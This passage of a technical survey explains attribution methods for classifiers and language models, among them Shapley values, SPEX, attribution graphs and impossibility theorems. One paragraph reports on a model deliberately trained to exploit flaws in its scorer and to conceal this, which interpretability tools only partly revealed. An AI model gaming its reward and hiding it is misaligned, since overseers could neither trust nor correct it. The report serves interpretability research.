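Heat maps made people more hesitant about a defective classifier, but not enough to reject it, even after a warning. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. Those scores measure how much a category depends on a particular concept, such as the tag, so they show what matters and not only where it is. However, a person has to think of the concept and name it in advance.

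Heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. For bone age, the similarity was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For dog breeds, it was 0.71 and 0.76, so the map matched the ideal more closely when the network didn't rely on the tag. A bright tag is weak evidence that a network uses it. A better test is to add or remove the tag and see whether the network's answer changes. With the blurred background, no heat map method reliably revealed the problem, even to someone who knew what to look for.

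*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any explanation method can expose an unknown cue, and argues more optimistically that some methods may be effective. But a method could score well and still not help people if they don't notice how the cue changes the map.

Some researchers now question whether the pixel is the right unit. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) instead highlights larger blobs, which are easier to recognise. In its user study, each participant saw 20 heat maps, five from each of four methods. Each map appeared next to a copy of the photo with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and participants had to name the object. They also chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. Both tasks test whether people can recognise the object in the highlighted area, so a map that correctly marked the snow behind a wolf would probably do badly on them.

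## A large language model and the words in its prompt

A list of words is easier to read than a map of pixels, because each word means something on its own. But a word's effect on a language model depends on the words around it. "Bad" counts against a film in "the acting is bad" and in its favour in "the acting is not bad". Some researchers therefore search for groups of words that matter together, and others trace contributions between units inside the model.

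### Tokens and attention

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a learned list of numbers. The model passes the lists for the text's tokens through a stack of layers and ends with a score for every token that could come next. It picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs again. With a different last step, the same design can classify a text, for instance as a positive or negative review.

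Almost all of these models are transformers. Part of each layer is an ordinary neural network that treats every position in the text separately. Information moves between positions only in the other part, called attention. To update one token, attention does the following:

1. It computes a query for that token, and a key and a value for every token it can draw on (in most chatbots, itself and the earlier ones). Each of these is a list of numbers.
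2. It compares the query with each key, which gives every token a relevance score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the tokens.
4. It averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the updated token's own numbers.

In the third step, each token's weight comes to depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "great" has a relevance score of 2 and "film" has 0, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If we add "superb", which also scores 2, the weight of "great" drops to 0.47, although its score is still 2. In the next layer, the keys, queries and values depend on these averages, so the relevance scores also depend on the other words.

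### A proof with one repeated word

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves, using inputs made from a single word, that a transformer cannot be an additive model of its tokens.

If an additive model gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, the text "perfect" scores 1.5 above the model's constant, "perfect perfect" scores 3 above it, and so on. Now give a transformer k copies of "perfect". All the keys are the same, so each copy gets a weight of 1/k. All the values are the same too, so their average is

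k × (1/k) × v = v

Every later step receives the same numbers whether k is 1 or 50, so the output is the same. No choice of the transformer's internal weights can change this. This also holds for transformers with many layers, because identical outputs from one layer are identical inputs to the next. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a model whose output depends on the first token alone.

The proof leaves out the numbers that real transformers add to each token to mark its position. With those, a model could in principle tell one "perfect" from fifty. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of realistic size could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. To test this, they trained three small transformers with position markers, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on texts made from ten words, where each text's true log-odds were the exact sum of its words' weights. When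 they repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while a simple network without attention roughly followed the sum.

The proof also depends on texts having different lengths. If every text has ten tokens, an average is a sum divided by ten, so a layer that weights all tokens equally is additive. Many attribution methods keep the length fixed by replacing each removed word with a marker, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a transformer is close to additive across the variants of a single prompt.

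A Shapley value is also defined for models that aren't additive, such as AND. The proof rules out a single set of word weights that predicts a transformer's output for texts of every length. In the experiment, each occurrence of "perfect" should have contributed 1.5, but the estimated Shapley values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

### Two scores for each token

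Leemann and colleagues propose a substitute called SLALOM, which copies the averaging step of attention. Each token i gets a value vᵢ and an importance sᵢ, and the output is

log-odds = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 1.5 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 0.2 and an importance of 0. Alone, "perfect" scores 1.5. Adding "the" lowers the score to 1.35, even though its value is positive, because it takes some of the weight from "perfect". An additive model would raise the score to 1.7. In a real film review, SLALOM also gave "the" a positive value but very little importance.

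If a model follows this formula exactly, 2n − 1 runs are enough to find both scores for n different tokens. Running each token alone gives its value, and running tokens in pairs gives their importances. Real models only approximate the formula, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of runs, much as LIME does.

The main tests of SLALOM used small models that classify film and restaurant reviews. When up to ten random tokens were deleted, the more accurate of its two versions predicted the new output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. On a more common test, which uses only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP. With 5,000 runs for each explanation, its two versions took 2 and 4 seconds, compared with 12 for SHAP.

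### "Not bad"

A negation shows what SLALOM still can't express. Suppose a classifier gives these log-odds that a review is positive:

| Words present | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2.0 |
| "not bad" | +1.0 |

Removing "not" lowers the output by 3.0, and removing "bad" lowers it by 1.5. These drops add up to 4.5, but the output is only 1.0. The Shapley values are +1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", which add up to 1.0. But a reader who sees −0.25 would expect the review to score higher without "bad", when it would actually fall to −0.5.

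SLALOM also fails here, because its output is an average of the tokens' values. If "not" has a value of −0.5 and "bad" has −2.0, "not bad" must score between them, so it can't score +1.0. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores single tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

An accurate list has a third entry:

−0.5 ("not") − 2.0 ("bad") + 3.5 (the two together) = +1.0

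This list gives the right output for all four rows of the table. With two words, we can find the third entry by running the model four times, but this becomes difficult with longer prompts.

### A thousand tokens

A prompt of n tokens has n single effects, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets.

| Tokens | Pairs | Groups of five | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 15,504 | about a million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 8 trillion | about 10³⁰¹ |

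Nobody can run a model on 10³⁰¹ variants of a thousand-token prompt, which is a page or two of text. Even a list of every pair of tokens would be far too long to read. An explanation that includes interactions is therefore practical only if most of them are negligible and someone can find the rest without checking every interaction.

### Searching for a few strong interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time give positive contributions to both "never" and "fails", which looks odd for "fails". SPEX instead reports the pair "never fails".

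SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of tokens. Each term is the group's coefficient multiplied by +1 if an even number of its tokens are present and by −1 if an odd number are. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.375 for the empty group, −0.625 for "not", +0.125 for "bad" and +0.875 for the pair. When both words are present, the output is −0.375 + 0.625 − 0.125 + 0.875 = 1.0. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the 3.5 listed above.

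For a long prompt, SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few tokens. It then works as follows:

1. It runs the model on batches of variants, with a marker in place of the missing words. The batches are designed so that the coefficients fall into 256 buckets, and each batch reveals only the total for every bucket. Since large coefficients are rare, many of the buckets contain just one.
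2. It repeats each batch after switching a fixed set of tokens, so that those present become absent and the reverse. If an odd number of the switched tokens belong to a bucket's large group, its total changes sign.
3. After enough switches, the pattern of signs identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique engineers use to repair garbled messages, so a few misleading signs do no harm.
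4. It uses the groups it has found to sort out buckets that contain more than one, and repeats until it finds no more.

With the settings Kang and colleagues use, a prompt of n tokens takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs. For 1,000 tokens that is about 38,000 runs, far fewer than the 8 trillion groups of five tokens but still a lot of computation for a large model.

When random words or sentences were removed from long inputs, SPEX's explanations predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that score each token separately. In one 128-sentence example from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, people had marked three sentences as necessary for the answer. SPEX identified the same three as the strongest three-way interaction.

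Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley is rolling away from the people on the track. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among both of these, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination led the model to respond to the original puzzle instead. Rewording the question without those four words could test this.

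### Using boosted trees to explain a language model

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of words interacts strongly, most of the smaller groups inside it, such as the pairs in a group of three, tend to interact strongly too. In two tasks, they took the strongest groups and dropped one token at a time from each. More than 80% of the smaller groups were also among the strongest.

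Boosted trees are good at learning this kind of pattern because a tree checks for one word and then for another. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random variants of the prompt, trains boosted trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the interactions from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate explanations. It was also 15 to 25% more accurate than a weighted sum of single tokens, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

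The method still requires considerable computation. The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs, or roughly 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word review. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set from the trees, but a list of 200 word groups is a long explanation. Butler and colleagues concede that people find interactions harder to read than single contributions. The trees also do badly when a large group matters but its smaller parts don't.

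The accuracy test also has a weakness. A random variant lacks about half the words, so the test mostly measures agreement on garbled texts that no user would write. SHAP scored below zero, worse than always guessing the average output, but the test may be unfair to it. Shapley values give the most weight to variants that are nearly complete or nearly empty, and a random variant of a long text is almost never either.

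*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that SPEX's agreement with human readers is hard to judge on HotpotQA. The annotators marked which passages were relevant, but they weren't asked how passages combine, which is what SPEX reports. The paper also notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

### Answers longer than one word

A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of words, and each one becomes an input to the next. SPEX and ProxySPEX reduce the whole answer to a single number. They keep the original answer fixed, remove words from the prompt and measure how probable the model still finds that answer. For an answer of m tokens,

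log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + ... + log P(token m, given all the earlier ones)

Because this is a sum, a prompt word's Shapley value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the answer's tokens.

But those separate values can mislead. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the river that runs through it, and the model answers "Paris, on the Seine". Without the word "France", the probability of "Paris" might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 2.20 in its natural logarithm. If "Paris" stays in the answer, though, the probability of "Seine" might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, a drop of 0.01, so "France" appears to contribute almost nothing to "Seine". In fact "France" matters a great deal to "Seine", but almost entirely through "Paris". If the model wrote a new answer without "France" in the prompt, it might name another capital and therefore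 another river.

Alternatively, the model can write a new answer for each variant of the prompt. Someone then has to choose how to measure the similarity between two answers, and each word's contribution depends on that choice.

A single number can also obscure a change in the part of the answer that a reader cares about. Both methods use perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token. Suppose that removing one prompt word lowers the log-probability of the crucial "not" in a 300-token answer by 3 and changes nothing else. The average falls by 0.01. Removing an instruction to write formally might lower every token's log-probability by 0.05, so the instruction would look five times as important as the word that determines whether the answer is yes or no.

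### Replacing parts of the model

Even a perfect list of interactions among words wouldn't explain how the model combines the words, so researchers also study the contributions of parts inside the model. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. They switched off sets of heads in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured its accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they took interactions into account in choosing which heads to keep than when they used only each head's individual contribution. This method can identify heads that matter together, but it doesn't explain what each head does.

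*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also tried to make the parts understandable. The obvious parts, the model's neurons (the units in the layers between attention steps), are hard to understand because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things.

They therefore trained a replacement for these neurons. It has millions of units, and the training penalises it for switching on many at once. Many of the units respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. Anthropic calls the units features, but here they are called internal features because they are not inputs. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

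The replacement is only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues tested one in an 18-layer research model, using prompts where the original model's most likely next token was correct but had a probability below 80%. With the replacement, the most likely token was the same in half of the cases.

To explain one particular output, they make three further changes. They add an error term wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's. They also copy the attention weights from the original run and hold them fixed, and do the same with the divisors that keep numbers in a convenient range. The altered model now gives exactly the original output for this prompt. Between one internal feature and the next, only multiplication and addition remain, so

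contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The total input to an internal feature is the sum of these contributions, and the feature switches on if the total is high enough. Each feature has its own formula, like the one for rent, with zero as the baseline. Completeness holds at every step as long as the error terms are included.

The result is an attribution graph, a network of points joined by arrows that lead from the prompt's tokens through internal features to the output. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the less influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the points and one in 500 arrows. Researchers then label the internal features, merge similar ones by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

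### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest example is a sum. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. A list of token contributions would presumably show that "36" and "59" both mattered. The attribution graph has two main pathways, which run in parallel:

| | Properties of the two numbers | Combination | Property of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | near 36, near 60 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | near 92 |
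| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 + 9 | ends in 5 |

The two pathways meet at the end, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model needs the middle column because an internal feature only receives a weighted sum. To detect directly that two numbers add up to 5, a single feature would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These cases contain the same four parts as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the weighted sums for each pair of cases add up to the same total. If both sums in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too, and the feature would also switch on for numbers that add up to 4 or 6. The model solves this by first recognising particular combinations, like entries in a times table, and then collecting those that give the same result.

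Ameisen and colleagues checked this in the original model by reversing the activity of selected internal features. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they reversed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. The experiment is better evidence for two separate pathways than for any exact account of the digits.

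In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1. A model learns to describe addition from people's descriptions, which is not how it learns to add.

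The researchers also found the "6 + 9" feature active in texts that aren't about arithmetic. One text cited volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore performs the same addition in more than one context, which a single graph couldn't have shown.

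### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the rest is in the error terms. These have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph can't trace influence back past them. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed about 22% of the signal it was trained to reproduce. In one example graph for the smaller research model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error terms. The problem is worst for unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, nearly everything active on the disguised words was error, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

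The graph leaves out attention for a different reason. Holding the attention weights fixed makes the contributions add up, but it also removes the part of the model that makes tokens depend on each other. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not the explanation for it, which is that attention picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it.

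The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they have seen many cases where this omission makes the graphs essentially useless. They suggest dividing each relevance score among pairs of internal features, one from the query and one from the key, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

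The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and which a familiar name turns off. If the model then makes up a fact about the person, part of the explanation is that those features were inactive. The graph omits them unless a researcher suspects they matter and adds them.

### Hypotheses that researchers can test

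The best argument for attribution graphs is that researchers can use them to predict how the original model will behave. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. If the path through Texas is real, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a removal test, which could only have shown that Texas mattered, because the specific new answer they predicted would be unlikely to appear by chance.

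The method can also reveal influences that a model has learned to hide. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that their coworkers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. After writing a poem, the model often added a second poem about the first. The graph linked this habit to internal features for the scoring flaws, and suppressing those features cut the probability of a second poem from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden goal, and they warn that the method would very likely miss important problems in a safety check.

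The tests are less demanding than they sound. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of internal features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. For each group, they reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so effects that work by changing attention couldn't appear.

A broader check compared how the altered model and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph that is accurate for each short step can therefore still be wrong about a long chain of steps.

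Each graph also covers just one prompt. To see whether the internal features stand for general ideas, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No internal feature was active in all twelve. The replacement had split what looks like a single step into many special cases, and larger replacements seemed to split it further. There are also weights that apply to all prompts, but many connect internal features that are never active together, so the strongest weights are often meaningless.

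These figures describe the method as of March 2025. Other researchers can now use it themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights, and a website for exploring the graphs. Training the replacement takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 2 billion weights, and over 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

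People still have to read the result. For one prompt, the default pruning left 55 points, which accounted for 70% of the inputs that mattered, while a version with 236 points accounted for 87%. They then have to decide what each point means, usually by looking at texts that activate it. Two-digit addition is one of the few subjects where researchers can check such a label against every possible case. When they did, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on texts alone. For example, they thought one feature meant that the sum ends in 5, but it responded only to 6 + 9.

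## What has been proved about contribution scores

Since 2022, researchers have proved that some of the failures in the earlier sections are unavoidable, so a bad baseline or the wrong method cannot explain all of them. If a model is complex enough, popular contribution scores cannot answer certain questions about it, however carefully someone computes them.

### Two functions with the same contribution

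Consider two models that have a single input:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, each model's output is 1 higher than its baseline output. Completeness therefore gives x a contribution of 1 in both models, because x is the only input. But raising x slightly from 1 increases f and lowers g, which peaks at x = ⅔. Someone who knows only the contribution can't tell which will happen.

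Such pairs are not rare exceptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they exist for every input and for any two kinds of behaviour near it, under four conditions:

- Completeness, with either a single baseline input or a set of them.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its term were the whole model.
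- A distant baseline: the feature can take any value within some distance of its actual one, and at least part of the baseline lies farther away.
- A rich class of models: the models that the user considers possible include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the last condition, because ReLU networks can reproduce any function made of joined straight pieces.

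The proof is by construction. Suppose the input x is 1, the baseline is 0, and we care about the model's behaviour for x between 0.8 and 1.2. In that range, let the output be 2 − x, which falls as x rises. To give x a contribution of +5, we set the output at 0 to −4 and draw a straight line from there to the output of 1.2 at x = 0.8. To make the contribution −5, we start the line at 6 instead. We could do the same for a model whose output rises near x = 1, so any contribution is compatible with any behaviour nearby.

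A user might look at the contributions to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The user has a lowest chance of being right among all the models where it would raise the output, and another among all those where it would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two chances can't add up to more than 1, whatever rule the user applies. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, because it is right half the time in both cases.

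A contribution of zero is no more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. That doesn't follow, because a model can have the same output at the baseline and at the actual input and still change steeply around the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for small enough changes to the input, the gradient (the plain slope) always separates features that affect the output from features that don't. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes, because they also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

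### Why a weighted sum escapes

In a weighted sum, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline, so we can recover the weight by dividing. In the rent example, distance from the centre contributed +100 euros for a flat 4 km closer in than average, and 100 / (−4) gives the weight of −25 euros per kilometre. We can then use the weight to predict the effect of any change in distance. Weighted sums don't meet the fourth condition, because they can't rise between the baseline and the input and then fall just beyond it.

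The same limit applies to an additive model with curves, even though its features don't interact. Both f and g are additive, since each has only one input. In the pneumonia model, a doctor can't tell from a contribution of +0.20 for age whether the predicted risk rises or falls at the patient's next birthday. The doctor can find out only from the whole age curve, which is available for this model but isn't included in a list of contributions.

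### Average cases and trained networks

The theorem is about worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign of a contribution is misleading in a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose n = 2, x = 1, and the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The contribution is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. In 31% of the models, a is between 0.5 and 4, so the contribution is negative even though raising x would raise the output.

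Their general result is that the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. This can fail unless the baseline inputs average zero, a condition they omit. With a single baseline of 0.8, for example, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models.

They then tested trained networks on five tables, including credit applications and wines, and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 versions of each case. There were two tasks:

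- Recourse: decide whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. A high contribution counted as a yes.
- Spurious features: decide whether the output reacts strongly to a feature, which would be bad news if the feature were a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A large contribution of either sign counted as a yes.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

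The way Bilodeau and colleagues read the contributions probably explains part of this. The flat's short distance from the centre added 100 euros to its rent, and a longer distance would lower the rent. Their recourse test would still have treated the +100 as a reason to increase the distance. A baseline at each feature's minimum avoids this mistake, because no value can lie below it. Integrated gradients did generally work better with that baseline than with one at the average.

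This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible way of reading the contributions. The experiments are better evidence against a common way of reading contributions than for the claim that contributions hold no information about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that reads SHAP and integrated gradients this way.

### Advice that has to jump

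People who want to change a decision need an explanation that shows how to change the inputs to get a different result. Many researchers also want explanations to be robust, so that a tiny change in the input never causes a sudden change in the explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that for some continuous models no attribution can meet both requirements.

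The function x² is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 0.25 and can move x by at most 1. Below −0.375, only lowering x works, so the attribution has to be negative. Above 0.375, only raising x works, so it has to be positive. In between, either direction works. A robust attribution can't jump from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere in this middle range. A user at that point gets no direction, although moving x either way would achieve the goal.

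Pointing each user to the nearest acceptable input always gives useful advice, but users with almost identical inputs can get very different advice. If a model rejects everything inside a circle, a user just left of the centre is told to move left, while a user just right of it is told to move right.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on an invented check that accepts a profile picture only if there is enough contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, every method produced a flat map, so none showed the user that darkening the background would help.

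The conflict disappears if the region of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The nearest acceptable input then changes smoothly as the user's input changes. A weighted sum with a pass mark meets this condition, but adding a squared feature can break it. Another remedy is to give users every direction that works instead of one. If neither is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because stable advice is no use if it doesn't help.

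### No best approximation everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all fit a weighted sum to the model but in different neighbourhoods. For g at x = 1, integrated gradients fits a line with a slope of 1, the average slope of g between 0 and 1. A gradient map uses the slope at x = 1, which is −2. Each line fits best in its own neighbourhood and poorly in the other, which is one reason explanations of the same loan decision can disagree.

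It has been proved that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For example, every straight line differs from x² by at least ½ somewhere between −1 and 1, so a line that fits x² closely near 1 must be wrong by at least ½ elsewhere in that range.

This result is weaker than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Few people expect a simple explanation to hold everywhere, but many expect it to hold near the input they asked about.

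*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking of them by contribution can't be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining. Retraining can change which of two near-duplicate features a model relies on more, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the problem. The proof takes four lines, and the computer program Lean has checked it.

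### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one. This started a separate dispute, which depends on what "relevant" means.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features guarantees the output if holding those features at their actual values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to such a set and removing any one feature from the set would break that guarantee.

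The simplest counterexample comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has these outputs:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75 overall, 1 when x₁ = 1, and 1.25 when x₂ = 1. Fixing x₁ first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it after x₂ lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it after x₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

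Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of input values. But each function has 16 combinations, and by their counts the problem affects at most about 10% of all combinations. An irrelevant input ranked highest in only 1.90% of the functions.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that such reversals also occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answered the objection that the examples are small and artificial by pointing out how many there are. Another objection is that real models often have continuous outputs. Létoffé and colleagues answered it with a continuous function for which the relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one gets ½.

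These counterexamples are correct, but the Shapley value still does what it is defined to do, which is to divide the difference between the output and the average output among the features. In the table above, that difference is +0.25, and x₂ = 1 is associated with above-average outputs. Marques-Silva and Huang ask which features are enough to determine the output. A reader who takes a list of Shapley values as an answer to that question will be misled, so their examples are a good reason to state clearly what such a list measures.

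Létoffé and colleagues propose replacement scores that keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. In their example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as they want. On 11 datasets, they compared the five features ranked highest by the new scores with the five ranked highest by SHAP, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.37 or less on seven datasets, though it reached 0.70 and 0.84 on two others. The two methods therefore usually disagree about the top features, but the comparison doesn't show which method is more useful.

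The new scores also fail to distinguish AND from OR when both inputs are 1, since each input gets ½ in both cases. In the rent formula, only area, distance and age together guarantee a rent of exactly 1,090 euros, so each gets a third. The same equal split made one of the alternatives to the Shapley value useless. Allowing the rent to vary by some tolerance could give the features different scores, but someone would have to choose the tolerance. The scores also never show whether a feature raised or lowered the rent.

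### How far the proofs reach

A theorem about every model in a class may cover strange models that nobody would train. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked which restrictions on the class affect whether explanations are informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other inputs that the user could not rule out from the output alone. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single pattern can be enough.

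Gradients are informative for straight lines, where one slope and one output determine the whole function. They stop being informative if the lines can have tiny wiggles, because a wiggle can tilt the slope at one point in any direction while barely changing the outputs. They become informative again if there is a limit on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change.

SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for one loan applicant depend on the average output and on the model's outputs for people who match the applicant on at least one feature. If features such as income can take any value, an exact match is extremely unlikely. A deep enough tree can therefore give a sample of other applicants any predictions without changing the first applicant's SHAP values. SHAP also fails for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, although it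 computes each curve's contribution correctly. Explaining any finite number of additional decisions doesn't help.

Limiting the depth of a tree makes SHAP informative. A tree with at most four questions on each path can give only 16 different outputs, so it can't fit arbitrary predictions. But the boosted model with 500 such trees is equivalent to a single tree up to 2,000 questions deep, so a depth limit would be little help to a lender.

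Contributions from real models sometimes contain useful information. In the Breakthrough experiment, for example, players won less often after losing the piece with the highest estimated Shapley value. A contribution measures a comparison with a baseline, and deleting a piece is close to that comparison. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues instead concerns what happens after a small change near the actual input.

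### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For f and g, someone can check whether raising x to 1.1 would help without a contribution score, by running the model once with that value, which gives 1.1 or 0.77.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether ten pixels that contain a watermark affect a model's output, which can't change faster than its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if a 5% change in the pixels changes the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method won't work for every pixel of a photo. It also requires access to the model, which a refused loan applicant doesn't have.

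Han and colleagues similarly advise people who still want a simple approximation to choose the neighbourhood first, because it determines which approximation is best.

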